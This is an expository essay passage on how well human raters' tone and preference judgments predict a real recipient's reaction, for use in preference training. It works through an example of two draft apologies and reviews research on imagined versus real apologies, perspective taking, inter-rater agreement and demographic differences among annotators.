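> draft B: 7 × (1 − *p*) + 6 × *p* = 7 − *p*

Draft A is better than draft B only when *p* is below one third. But *p* can differ between the drafts, because polish can itself arouse suspicion. If Marcus knows that Priya normally writes two lines without a greeting, draft A is more likely to make him suspicious. With a 40 percent chance of suspicion for A and 10 percent for B, A scores 6.4 and B scores 6.9, so B is better.

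The rater doesn't know *p*, and it isn't clear what the rater should assume about authorship. One rater may imagine that Priya wrote the drafts herself, because Marcus will read them that way. Another may judge them as a machine's work and give the heartfelt passages less weight. Unless the instructions specify which author to assume, the pooled ratings mix answers to two different questions. Instructions written when few people used AI for their e-mail may also specify the wrong assumption once many do, since the typical recipient's *p* has presumably risen.

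### Facts that would reverse the choice

A rater could reasonably prefer draft B based on the text alone. Each of the following facts, if true, would strengthen or overturn that judgment.

| Fact | Why it matters | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| People in the room blamed Marcus for the gaps. | B offers to tell them the delay was Priya's fault. | B |
| Marcus improvised so well that nobody noticed the gaps. | B's offer would reveal a problem he had managed to hide. | A |
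| Marcus has complained that Priya never seems to care when she lets people down. | B shows hardly any feeling, which is exactly his complaint. | A |
| Priya sent him the text of A in March. | He will recognize it. | B |
| Marcus has watched Priya use AI for her e-mail. | He will doubt that A's feelings are hers. | B |

Developers can give raters some context of this kind, but Priya may not know all of these facts herself. Marcus might have kept quiet about the blame out of politeness, and people don't usually say that they have started to suspect a colleague's e-mails.

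The facts also matter in combination. If nobody noticed the gaps and Marcus has watched Priya use AI, draft A doesn't expose him but sounds fake, and he might be happiest with draft B without its last offer, a version the rater isn't shown. Because the request includes none of these facts, one careful rater can choose A and another B, and each would be right about a plausible Marcus.

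## Asking raters to imagine being the recipient

A developer who wants raters to judge a message as Marcus would can tell them to imagine being him. This takes only one extra line in the instructions, and people often give each other the same advice. But it helps only if people can predict how they would react to a message they haven't received.

### What the instructions ask for

Studies that collect ratings of tone give raters quite different instructions. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) asked raters to "consider you read this email from a colleague" and rate its politeness from 1 to 5. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) asked raters which of two messages sounded warmer or more caring, and warned them, "You are judging the language use, not how the text personally affects you." *Artificial Impressions* (2025) also had raters choose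 the warmer of two messages, but asked them to answer as they thought other people would, partly to discourage answers that merely make the rater look good.

Suppose a rater is told to judge only the language of Priya's two drafts. Draft A is full of feeling and draft B has hardly any, so the rater picks A as the warmer one, even if it makes them wince. This applies the convention standard fairly, since A has more of the usual signs of warmth. But the wince was the rater's best evidence of how warm the draft would feel to a reader, and they had to ignore it.

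Asking raters to imagine that a colleague sent them the e-mail lets them react as a recipient might. However, each rater has to invent the colleague, and one may think of a friend while another thinks of a rival. The question also asks how polite the e-mail is, not how the rater would feel on getting it, so a rater in a hurry can skip the imagining and judge only the wording, and nobody could tell from the rating.

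Raters asked to answer for other people predict what most people would think. A rater who can't stand gushing e-mails can set that aside and report that most people like them. This is useful when the recipient is typical. But if the recipient shares the rater's distaste, a rater who follows the instruction well will predict the wrong reaction.

The instruction about the colleague is closest to the question Priya needs answered. It relies on the assumption that people who imagine receiving a message react as actual recipients do. Psychologists have tested this assumption with apologies.

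### Imagined apologies and real ones

In *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (2011), David De Cremer, Madan Pillutla and Chris Reinders Folmer used a trust game. A participant gets 10 euros and can give money to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever the participant gives, and the partner decides how much to send back. If the participant gives all 10 euros, the partner has 30 and could return 15, leaving both better off. In the experiment, the partner returned only 5. Some participants then received an apology from the partner, and others imagined receiving one.

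People who imagined receiving the apology valued it more highly than people who received it. Those who imagined it also trusted the partner with more money afterwards, so the result is harder to explain as a quirk of how people use rating scales.

A plausible reason is that people who imagine an apology picture the one they would like to get, while the people who received one still had only 5 euros.

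Unlike the raters in the previous section, the people who imagined receiving the apology weren't missing the facts. They knew about the game, the partner and the 5 euros, and still overestimated the apology. So a rater who was fully briefed on Priya and Marcus might still make this kind of error. But a stingy stranger in a laboratory is very different from a colleague of nine years.

### Apologies under pressure

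Raters who overrate all apologies are less of a problem for preference training than raters who rank them differently than the recipients do. Several experiments are relevant to ranking because they compare apologies offered freely with apologies made under pressure.

Risen and Gilovich (2007), in *Target and Observer Differences in the Acceptance of Questionable Apologies*, staged offenses against real people while others watched. Scientific American's *The Sorriest Animal* describes the procedure. In one experiment, students joined an online discussion, and the experimenter asked one of them, the target, whether the United States was doing everything it could for the equal rights of its gay citizens. Most targets said no, and the researchers excluded the seven of 49 who said yes. The experimenter, posing as another student, then told the target to move to Australia or Canada and stop being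 "such an ungrateful baby".

One of three versions followed, chosen at random. In the first, the offender immediately admitted being too harsh and apologized. In the second, the offender typed the same apology, but only after another fake student demanded it. In the third, the offender did not apologize.

The targets found the two apologizers equally likable, were willing to work with either again, and thought both deserved the same pay for taking part. The observers did not want to deal with the one who had apologized under pressure again, and recommended paying that person less. Both groups most disliked the offender who never apologized.

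The other experiment used a five-minute game in which one player described a toy construction and the target tried to copy it, earning 25 cents for each matching piece. The player gave confusing directions and then chatted on his phone for a minute and a half. Targets again reacted the same way to voluntary and forced apologies, and stayed angry if there was no apology. Observers judged the forced apology more harshly than no apology at all. According to Scientific American, Risen and Gilovich suggest that observers gave the player who didn't apologize the benefit of the doubt because the call might have been an emergency, whereas a player who apologized was admitting that he had no good excuse.

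Risen and Gilovich ran three more studies to find out why targets are so accommodating. They found that targets want other people to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Targets also follow the social script of accepting apologies more closely than observers do.

This makes it hard to settle the matter by asking the recipient. If Marcus writes back "Don't worry about it!", he may be following the script while still fuming. A rater who predicted that he would be annoyed might be right about his mood even though his reply doesn't show it.

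### Conflicting results

*How Voluntariness of Apologies Affects Actual and Hypothetical Victims' Perceptions* (Jehle, Miller and colleagues, 2012) compared real victims with people who only imagined being victims. In the first of two studies, an accomplice of the experimenters insulted the participants, then apologized freely, apologized under pressure (with or without consequences for refusing), or didn't apologize. Participants thought better of the offender after any apology than after none, but they treated offenders who apologized under pressure more harshly than those who apologized freely. In the second study, participants read about the insult and imagined being the victim. They didn't distinguish between the types of apology.

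So the people who ignored the pressure were the real targets in one paper and the imaginary victims in the other.

Hashimoto and Karasawa (2011), in *Victim and Observer Asymmetries in Their Reactions to an Apology*, gave 136 undergraduates short stories and asked them to take the part of either the victim or an observer. A coerced apology made the observers more willing to forgive, but not the victims. Allan, de Mott and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of voluntariness of apologies on victims' responses in restorative justice*, ran three studies with 164, 121 and 236 people, all imagining themselves as victims. In all three studies, participants considered voluntary apologies more sincere and more acceptable than ordered ones. In two, they were also more forgiving after a voluntary apology, though they wanted about as much retribution either way.

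| Study | Real recipients | People imagining being the recipient | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risen and Gilovich | Treated free and forced apologies alike | Not compared | Preferred free apologies |
| Jehle and colleagues | Preferred free apologies | Treated them alike | Not compared |
| Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2011 | Not compared | Forced apology didn't help | Forced apology helped (observers were imaginary too) |
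| Allan and colleagues | Not compared | Preferred free apologies | Not compared |

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because observers judge how one person treats another, while people imagining themselves as the victim predict their own reaction. Evidence about one position therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Rating instructions can put a rater in either position: "judge the language" makes them an observer, while "you read this email from a colleague" makes them imagine being the recipient.

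The results for real recipients conflict, possibly because the experiments were designed differently. Pressure meant a scolding from a bystander in one paper and could include consequences in the other. The offenses also differed, as did the questions. Jehle and colleagues asked about punishment, while the targets in the online discussion rated the offender's character and pay. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters.

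The findings on imaginary victims also call for statistical caution, because Jehle and colleagues compared real and imaginary victims across two separate studies. Finding a difference in one study but not in the other is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second study may have missed it. This is more likely given that the 521 participants in Allan and colleagues' study readily imagined that an ordered apology would be worth less to them.

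The relationship between the two people may also matter. Hashimoto and Karasawa (2016), in *When and by Whom Are Apologies Considered?*, gave 116 Japanese students two stories. In one, a member of a work group didn't do their share, and the victim had to do extra work and still got a poor evaluation from the supervisor, similar to what happened to Marcus. The group was due either to last a year or to meet only once. The offender's apology was either brief and reluctant or fuller, more remorseful and unprompted. In the other story, the victim was accidentally injured by either a friend or someone with no stated connection.

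Averaged over both stories, the better apology raised observers' forgiveness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale when the offender was a near stranger to the victim, and by 1.21 points when the offender was someone close. For people in the victim's role, it raised forgiveness by 1.64 points with a near stranger but by only 0.42 with someone close, which could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that victims who must keep dealing with the offender mainly want to repair the relationship, so they have less reason to examine the apology closely.

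In the story about the work group, people who imagined a year with the offender were slightly less forgiving after the fuller apology (3.57) than after the grudging one (3.83). Observers in the same situation were slightly more forgiving after the fuller apology (4.16) than after the grudging one (3.81). With about 15 people in each condition, this is weak evidence. But if the pattern held up, a rater and Marcus could prefer opposite drafts for reasons unrelated to the rater's taste in prose.

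Closeness can't resolve the whole conflict. The targets in Risen and Gilovich dealt with complete strangers and still ignored the pressure. Everyone in the 2016 study was only imagining the situation, so the "victims'" answers show how people expect to treat a close colleague, which may differ from how they actually do.

### Errors that change the choice

When the same person compares both drafts, a constant error cancels. The overestimate that De Cremer and colleagues found may be an error of that kind. But two raters can overestimate a pair of drafts by the same amount on average and still choose differently. In this table the scores are made up, on a seven-point scale:

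| Reader | Draft A | Draft B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, on receiving the message | 3.0 | 3.5 | B |
| Rater who overestimates both drafts by 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | B |
| Rater who overestimates A by 2.5 and B by 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | A |

Both raters are equally far off on average, but only one rater's scores would train the model to write the wrong draft. We can't use the trust game to distinguish these raters, because it compared a real apology with an imagined one, not a long apology with a short one.

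There is some reason to suspect that the distortion is uneven. Draft A is almost all apology, while a good part of draft B is an offer to do something. If raters who imagine being the recipient overvalue apologetic words in particular, they will overrate A more than B. The distortion could be larger still if one of the drafts didn't apologize at all. If Priya were choosing between draft A and a note saying that she had already told everyone in the room whose fault the gaps were, the overestimate would apply only to draft A.

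In Risen and Gilovich's phone-call experiment, the targets' ratings imply that they would choose a forced apology over silence, while the observers' ratings favor silence. Raising or lowering all the observers' ratings by the same amount can't fix this error, because the order would stay the same. A reward model trained on those ratings would rank the two options in the wrong order for recipients, and adding more observers would only increase the model's confidence in that order.

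However, in the experiments with real targets, the researchers varied the circumstances of the apology. In the online discussion, the free and forced apologies used the same words. Raters who compare drafts A and B instead see different words in the same circumstances. So these experiments show that a person's role can reverse a ranking of apologies. They don't show how often this happens when both apologies are voluntary and only the wording differs, which is the case that matters most for preference training.

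### Whether imagining improves accuracy

Even if raters make errors when they imagine being Marcus, they might make worse ones when they don't. The most thorough test is by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). About two thirds of the 336 people they surveyed expected that imagining yourself in another person's place would make you better at reading them. The researchers say they began with the same expectation. They then ran 25 experiments and kept looking for a case where it was true.

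Most of the early experiments used standard tests with strangers, such as naming the emotion on a face, telling a real smile from a fake one and detecting lies. In later ones, people predicted what a partner, or a stranger they had just met, would think of jokes, films, artworks or opinions. In each experiment, researchers told some participants to take the other person's perspective. They gave the others no special instruction, or told them to use whatever strategy they thought best.

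In the tests with strangers, people told to take the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so and generally took longer. But across all 25 experiments, they were slightly less accurate than people who weren't given the instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations. The average person who took the other's perspective did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the comparison group. Eyal and colleagues don't have a good explanation for the drop and don't insist on it. They conclude more firmly that they found no consistent gain in accuracy.

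The comparison group in these experiments was already trying to predict the other person's answers. A rater with no special instruction may not be doing that, and may just pick the draft they like. Telling such a rater to think about Marcus could help by getting them to predict his reaction, even if it doesn't make them better at predicting it. Eyal and colleagues similarly allow that politicians might consult what they already know about citizens' views only if reminded.

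Raters can sometimes reasonably go by their own taste. In several of the experiments, another group had to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. This made their predictions much more self-centered but not significantly less accurate. Eyal and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better by giving their own. If a rater resembles Marcus, asking "Which would you rather get?" may work as well as asking "Which would Marcus rather get?"

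Perspective taking can help when everyone knows the direction of the error. Eyal and colleagues used a story in which a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Readers know where the violin is, so they tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container first. Readers who took her perspective made this mistake less. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people read each other's minds, concludes that perspective taking helps only in very specific circumstances.

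Raters are also prone to a known error of this kind, because they have read Priya's request for a warm apology and Marcus hasn't. *Lifting the curse of knowing* reports an experiment on a similar problem, in which readers had private information about whether a speaker was being sarcastic or sincere and had to judge how the addressee would take the message. Readers who knew about the sarcasm tended to assume that the addressee would notice it. Feedback on their accuracy improved their judgments but didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when they saw how addressees had actually understood the messages. This suggests that reminding raters to think of the recipient, or even scoring their accuracy, may help less than showing them how real recipients understood similar messages.

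### Asking the other person

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's life with asking the partner questions. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted the other's answers, on a seven-point scale, to 20 opinion questions, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the questions, without using the numbered scale.

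| Preparation | Exactly right out of 20 | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day as their partner | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 6.35 and 7.43 | 13.53 and 14.45 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking the partner about everything gave more than twice as many correct answers as imagining being the partner. People who imagined got fewer answers right than people who could use any strategy (3.95 against 4.90), but that difference could be chance. Their predictions were, however, reliably further from the partner's answers on average. Imagining didn't help even people who had shared ten years of life with their partner, whereas a rater has never met Marcus.

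The last column is evidence that raters can't reliably flag their own doubtful judgments. People who had imagined their partner's day thought they had done nearly as well as people who had just heard the answers, and the groups gave almost the same confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer who keeps only the comparisons that raters feel sure about therefore can't count on those being the accurate ones.

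Asking helped only with the questions that the couples had discussed. On the rest, people who had asked did no better than people who had used any strategy they liked. How far Marcus's answer about one message carries over to the next matters because a developer can't show him every message that someone might send him. The couples' experiment was a hard test of this, because the answers to its questions were unrelated to one another. Reactions to messages are probably more consistent. If Marcus tells Priya that he finds long apologies embarrassing, she has also learned something about how he will react to the next long apology.

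## Why raters disagree about tone, and what their backgrounds explain

Some people find long apologies embarrassing and others find them touching, so a developer who shows drafts A and B to ten raters will probably get a split vote. How the developer should respond depends on why the raters disagree.

Some raters may be careless. A rater paid by the task can pick the longer draft without finishing either. Others may find a draft ambiguous. Draft B ends with an offer to tell everyone in the room that the delay was Priya's fault, which could sound generous or could seem to reopen an awkward subject, and the same rater might hear it differently on Monday and on Thursday. Raters also differ in lasting ways. One who dislikes displays of feeling at work will choose draft B today and again next month.

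| Source of disagreement | Does the same rater repeat the choice later? | Do some messages cause more of it than others? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Usually not | Not much |
| Ambiguity in the text | Not always | Yes |
| Lasting differences between people | Yes | Yes, where the message touches on the difference |

The table is only a rough guide. A careless rater can still be perfectly consistent, by always clicking on the left-hand draft. The instructions can also cause disagreement, for instance if they don't explain what "professional" means.

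Carelessness is the easiest of the three to catch. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, had people score how warm and how competent social media posts portrayed someone to be. They mixed in instructions such as "Please assign a +3 score" and some of 229 posts that they had already scored themselves and thought unambiguous. If a rater got more than a fifth of those posts wrong, the researchers reviewed all of that rater's work and typically threw it out. This works because some posts have an obvious answer, so it can't be used to check a rater's choice between drafts A and B, which has no obvious answer.

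### Measuring agreement

Researchers often sum up agreement between raters with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

> alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For scores on a scale, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference between two scores. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of scores for the same message. The expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of scores in the dataset, whichever messages they belong to, which is roughly what we would see if raters had handed out the same scores at random. In this small made-up example, two raters score four e-mails from 1 to 5:

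| E-mail | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences average 1.5. The eight scores can form 28 pairs, whose squared differences average 2.71. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/2.71, or 0.45. If the raters agreed perfectly, the squared differences between them would all be zero and alpha would be 1, its maximum. Alpha is about 0 when raters agree no better than chance, and negative when they agree less than chance.

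Alpha also depends on the choice of messages. If the four e-mails had been about equally polite, the scores would have been closer together overall and the expected disagreement smaller. The same one-point differences between raters would have lowered alpha much more.

### How far raters agree about tone

The politeness ratings in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* are useful here because they concern office e-mail. They belong to the POPQUORN dataset. The researchers recruited 506 people who matched the US population in age, sex and race, and asked each to imagine getting 50 e-mails from a colleague. The e-mails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and other participants had rewritten nearly two thirds of them to sound more polite. The raters gave 25,042 scores to 3,718 e-mails, an average of 6.7 per e-mail.

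Alpha was 0.43. The raters agreed on the general pattern, giving the original e-mails an average of 2.8 out of 5 and the rewritten ones 3.6, but they often disagreed about individual e-mails. The researchers had picked the originals to include many impolite ones, which widens the range of scores and makes a high alpha easier to reach. Raters would probably agree less about Drafts A and B, because both are attempts at the same polite message.

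*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* comes closer to this situation because its raters compared two similar texts and picked the warmer one. The AI model Llama 3.3 wrote 150 pairs of short messages. The two requests behind each pair differed only in whether they described the recipient as female or male. In one pair, the user wanted a friend to donate to a charity. Seven volunteers judged these pairs, with two volunteers per pair. The researchers also had paid raters judge 140 pairs of political arguments, with three raters per pair.

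For both kinds of text, raters chose the version for women as warmer significantly more often, but they agreed poorly about individual pairs. The paper gives the range of alpha as 0.09 to 20.2. The second number must be a misprint, since alpha can't exceed 1. The decimal point is probably misplaced, and the correct value would then be about 0.20. That would fit the paper's description of the agreement as low and be less than half of POPQUORN's figure.

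Raters who disagree on individual pairs can still establish a clear overall trend. If every rater had a 60 percent chance of choosing the version for women on any pair, two raters would disagree on nearly half the pairs, but the preference would still be easy to detect over 300 judgments. So a developer can know that one style generally strikes people as warmer and still have very little idea which of two particular messages a given reader would find warmer.

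The wording of the question may also have lowered agreement. Raters judged which message sounded "warmer, more emotional, more caring in tone or more focused on togetherness". Draft A is clearly more emotional than draft B, but a rater could reasonably think B is more caring because it offers to repair the damage. The rater can't record both judgments on the form.

### What averaging can do

Developers and researchers often average several ratings per message. This removes a lot of noise, but how much it helps depends on whose reaction they want to predict.

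Treat POPQUORN's 0.43 as the reliability of one reader, meaning the correlation between the scores of two readers picked at random. Call it *r*. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers, meaning its correlation with the average of *k* other readers:

> reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For seven readers, about as many as POPQUORN had per e-mail, this is 3.01/3.58, or 0.84, so a second panel of seven would rank the e-mails in much the same order as the first.

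The data from Ayesh and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. Their raters scored how trustworthy, sociable and competent a post made its subject, such as Hillary Clinton, seem. Trustworthiness and sociability are the components of warmth in their scheme. These scores concern a person rather than the tone of a message, but the arithmetic is the same. Alpha was 0.60 for trustworthiness, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. Each post had four to seven raters. When the researchers randomly split these raters into two halves, the halves' average scores correlated at 0.76, 0.68 and 0.56. With two and a half raters per half, the formula predicts 0.79, 0.71 and 0.52.

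Priya isn't writing to a panel, however. She is writing to one person, and a different formula gives the correlation between a panel's average and the score of one further reader:

> correlation with one further reader = √(reliability of the average × *r*)

| Readers in the panel | Correlation with another panel of the same size | Correlation with one further reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
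| 3 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The middle column rises to 1, while the last column levels off at about 0.66, the square root of 0.43. As a panel grows, its average settles on what its members have in common. The further reader's score also reflects that reader's own taste and mood, and a larger panel provides no information about those.

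If scores follow a bell curve, this correlation means that a panel of seven and one further reader would prefer the same e-mail from a random pair about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An unlimited panel would raise the agreement to 73 percent.

These numbers depend on some assumptions:

- Alpha behaves like a correlation between two readers, which is only approximately true.
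- The readers make their errors independently. If they all share a weakness for polish, the panel will look more accurate than it is.
- The further reader comes from the same population as the panel and answers the same question with the same information.

The calculation also counts a reader's general severity as disagreement. This severity cancels out when one person compares two drafts, so raters may do better than 70 percent on comparisons. But two drafts of one apology are harder to rank than two random e-mails because they are more alike. Some of the shortfall from 1 also comes from the further reader's inconsistency. If someone would give an e-mail a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow, nobody can predict the score exactly.

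Marcus doesn't meet the third condition, because he isn't a random American imagining a colleague, and he knows things about Priya that no panel does. So 0.66 is the limit on how well raters could predict recipients if recipients were just more raters, rather than an estimate of how well they can predict real ones. Even in that simpler case, a very large panel would often be wrong about one person.

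### Average differences between groups

If individual taste limits what a panel can predict, a developer might hope that people's backgrounds explain some of that taste. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* tested this with a regression, which estimates how far each characteristic shifts a rater's score when the e-mail and the other characteristics stay the same. These are some of the results, in points on the five-point politeness scale:

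| Raters | Compared with | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| Women | Men | −0.04 |
| College degree | High-school education | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | High-school education | −0.14 |
| Aged 50 to 54 | Youngest group | +0.31 |

These differences are all statistically significant, but small next to the 0.8 points that separated the original e-mails from the rewritten ones. They are also a poor guide to how any two people's scores will compare. If individual scores for an e-mail typically vary by about one point around their group's average, a randomly chosen Black rater would score the e-mail higher than a randomly chosen Asian rater about 55 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

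Such shifts may not matter for preference training, because a group's average shift cancels in a comparison, just as an individual examiner's severity does.

Some of the shifts may not be real, because the regression allowed for differences between e-mails but not between individual raters. Each rater scored about 50 e-mails, so if a small group includes one very harsh person, the regression treats that person's 50 low scores as 50 separate pieces of evidence that the group is harsh.

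Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the original analysis for another part of POPQUORN, in which 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. They reproduced the published group effects, but when they gave each rater a personal baseline, every significant effect of group membership disappeared. They didn't reanalyze the politeness ratings, but that regression has the same structure, so its margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The difference of 0.04 between men and women looks especially fragile.

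The comments that POPQUORN's raters scored for offensiveness already had scores from an earlier project. The average scores of POPQUORN's White raters had a correlation of 0.66 with those earlier scores, compared with only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. The researchers took this as a sign that White raters had probably produced the earlier scores, and they warned that a system trained on those scores could fail other groups.

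The averaging calculation suggests that the correlations differ because the groups have different numbers of raters per comment. In a sample that matches the US population, a comment with eight or nine ratings will have about six from White raters and often just one from a Black or an Asian rater. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Alpha for these ratings was 0.29, and with that reliability, a correlation of 0.66 for six raters would fall to about 0.42 for one rater, even if all the groups read the comments the same way. The groups may still read comments differently, but these correlations aren't good evidence that they do.

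### Differences that change a choice

Two groups can give the same average score and still rate individual messages differently, if they respond to different things in them. Aljanaideh (2026), in *Gender and Politeness Perception*, looked for such differences between the men and women who had rated POPQUORN's e-mails. Their average scores were nearly the same, 3.33 for the men and 3.30 for the women.

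He then used a language model to sort each word's uses by context and looked for the contexts where men's and women's scores differed most. Women gave higher scores than men to e-mails with formal wording, such as "to whom it may concern" or "I appreciate you bringing this to my attention", and lower scores to those with informal wording, such as "haven't seen my new swing" or "THANK YOU!!" In e-mails containing the word "nice", men's scores clustered in the middle and women's at both ends, a difference that an average would hide.

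A search like this will always turn up some differences, because it checks many words and keeps the most extreme results. Aljanaideh therefore ran a second test. He had GPT-4 score each e-mail for formality and compared those scores with the politeness scores. The correlation was 0.40 for men and 0.47 for women, a difference that was unlikely to be due to chance. The test used the same e-mails as the search, so it isn't fully independent.

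To see how this could affect a choice, suppose that Priya has a formal draft and an informal one. The scores are made up:

| Group | Formal draft | Informal draft | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | Informal |
| Women | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | Formal |

Neither group is more severe, so a developer who compared only their averages would see no problem. But whichever group supplied more raters would decide which style wins. An average shift, like POPQUORN's 0.19 for Black raters, could be many times larger without changing any choices.

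The difference between men and women is much smaller than it appears in the table. Formality accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in men's average scores (a correlation of 0.40) and about 22 percent in women's (0.47). Both groups generally found formal e-mails more polite. They also agreed fairly well about the standard signs of politeness, such as expressions of gratitude, none of which were among the most divisive features. So gender would mostly matter when two drafts are otherwise close.

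Maurer and colleagues found similar patterns in judgments of offensive language. Once their analysis gave each rater a separate baseline, no group in the POPQUORN dataset was more easily offended overall. However, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Effects like these are less dependable than they look. When the researchers split the raters of another dataset into two similar groups who had judged the same comments, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

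### Groups and individuals

Even a real difference between groups may not help predict what an individual member is like. Inferring an individual's traits from the group average is called the *ecological fallacy*. For example, if women on average prefer formal e-mails a little more than men do, many women will still prefer informal ones.

The examples in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) show how much members of one group can disagree. Eight people rated how offensive it was to write "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Of the two raters aged 50 to 54, one gave it a 1, the lowest score, and the other gave it a 5, the highest. The paper presents this as an example of disagreement, so it is an extreme case, but a prediction based only on age group would have given both raters the same score.

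In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict how a person will rate a comment. They took 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic, and trained a model to predict each person's judgments. One version learned only from the individuals' own ratings. Another also had a component for each group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. For a third, the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random, so that group membership carried no information about them.

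The real groups did no better than the shuffled ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. The other differences weren't significant either.

Group membership had little room to improve the predictions in this test, because the model had already seen examples of each person's judgments. Someone who knows how Marcus reacted to twenty earlier e-mails doesn't gain much from learning his age, but his age could still help someone who knows nothing else about him.

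Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a model on five kinds of judgment, including POPQUORN's politeness scores. They gave it either the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number that identified the rater. The personal details helped a little when the model predicted new judgments by raters it had already seen, and the number helped much more. The personal details added almost nothing when it predicted the judgments of people it had never seen.

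The researchers found that the details helped with familiar raters mainly when a rater had a unique combination of characteristics. POPQUORN had only one Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree among its politeness raters, so her details identified her and the model could learn her personal habits. The details brought no consistent gain for raters with common profiles, such as the 24 White women in their sixties with college degrees.

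The evidence is mixed. When the researchers told a model without special training about the rater, its predictions of politeness improved slightly, but its predictions of most other judgments did not. They also cite a study in which group characteristics helped more than the rater's identity. But *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of eight datasets that supports their conclusion. In it, characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between raters.

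If Marcus is like these raters, a developer would learn little about his taste in apologies from the fact that he is, say, a 45-year-old man with a degree. A few of his reactions to earlier messages would be more informative. (Some developers build models that predict how each group of raters would respond, and these results limit what such models can do for a single recipient.)

The success of the identifying number shows that raters have stable habits, so their disagreement isn't all carelessness. But one of the easiest habits to learn is that a certain rater gives high scores to everything, and that habit cancels out when two of the rater's scores are compared. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from differences that would change which message is chosen.

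### Language and culture

All the raters in POPQUORN and in both of Orlikowski's studies lived in the United States, so differences between countries could be larger than the small differences between these American groups.

*TyDiP* (2022), a study of politeness in nine languages, had people rate sentences in their own language and in English. For all nine languages, raters agreed with one another substantially more in their own language than in English. The researchers suggest that people judge politeness less precisely in a foreign language. This is plausible, since a learner may know what "I feel truly awful" means without knowing whether an office worker in Chicago would find it excessive. But the English sentences came from an earlier project, so they may just have been harder to judge.

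Differences in raters' English are mostly a matter of skill, so they are easier to deal with than differences in taste. A developer can test raters' English or hire native speakers. Cultural differences are harder to deal with, because two fluent speakers may have grown up with different ideas about how much feeling belongs in a work e-mail.

The evidence on culture is thin. In one dataset that Maurer and colleagues analyzed, raters from several countries judged whether comments were toxic. Country mattered mainly in combination with other factors, such as age or social status for raters from Egypt. Toxicity isn't the same as tone, so this doesn't settle how much an Egyptian and an American would disagree about Priya's drafts.

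Apparent cultural differences can also arise by chance. In another dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters reacted differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. But Hindu raters had happened to receive more of these comments, which they tended to rate as not hateful. A developer who didn't check how the comments were distributed might have mistaken this for a religious difference in how people read slang.

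### Information or error

Many researchers now argue that a rater who disagrees with the majority may have noticed something real. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* describes raters' disagreements on its more subjective tasks as "not mistakes but rather valid differences in views". On this view, a developer who keeps only the majority's answer throws away information about everyone else.

In *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), raters identified the values behind short arguments. One argument was that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One rater connected this with equal opportunities for all, and another with achievement and security. Both readings are sensible, and neither is a mistake that more training would correct.

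They also trained models to predict, from the text alone, which arguments four raters would disagree about. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. If disagreement came only from carelessness, it would be spread randomly across texts, and no model could predict it this well. But the result doesn't show whether a text divides people because it has two good readings or because it is difficult and many of them get it wrong.

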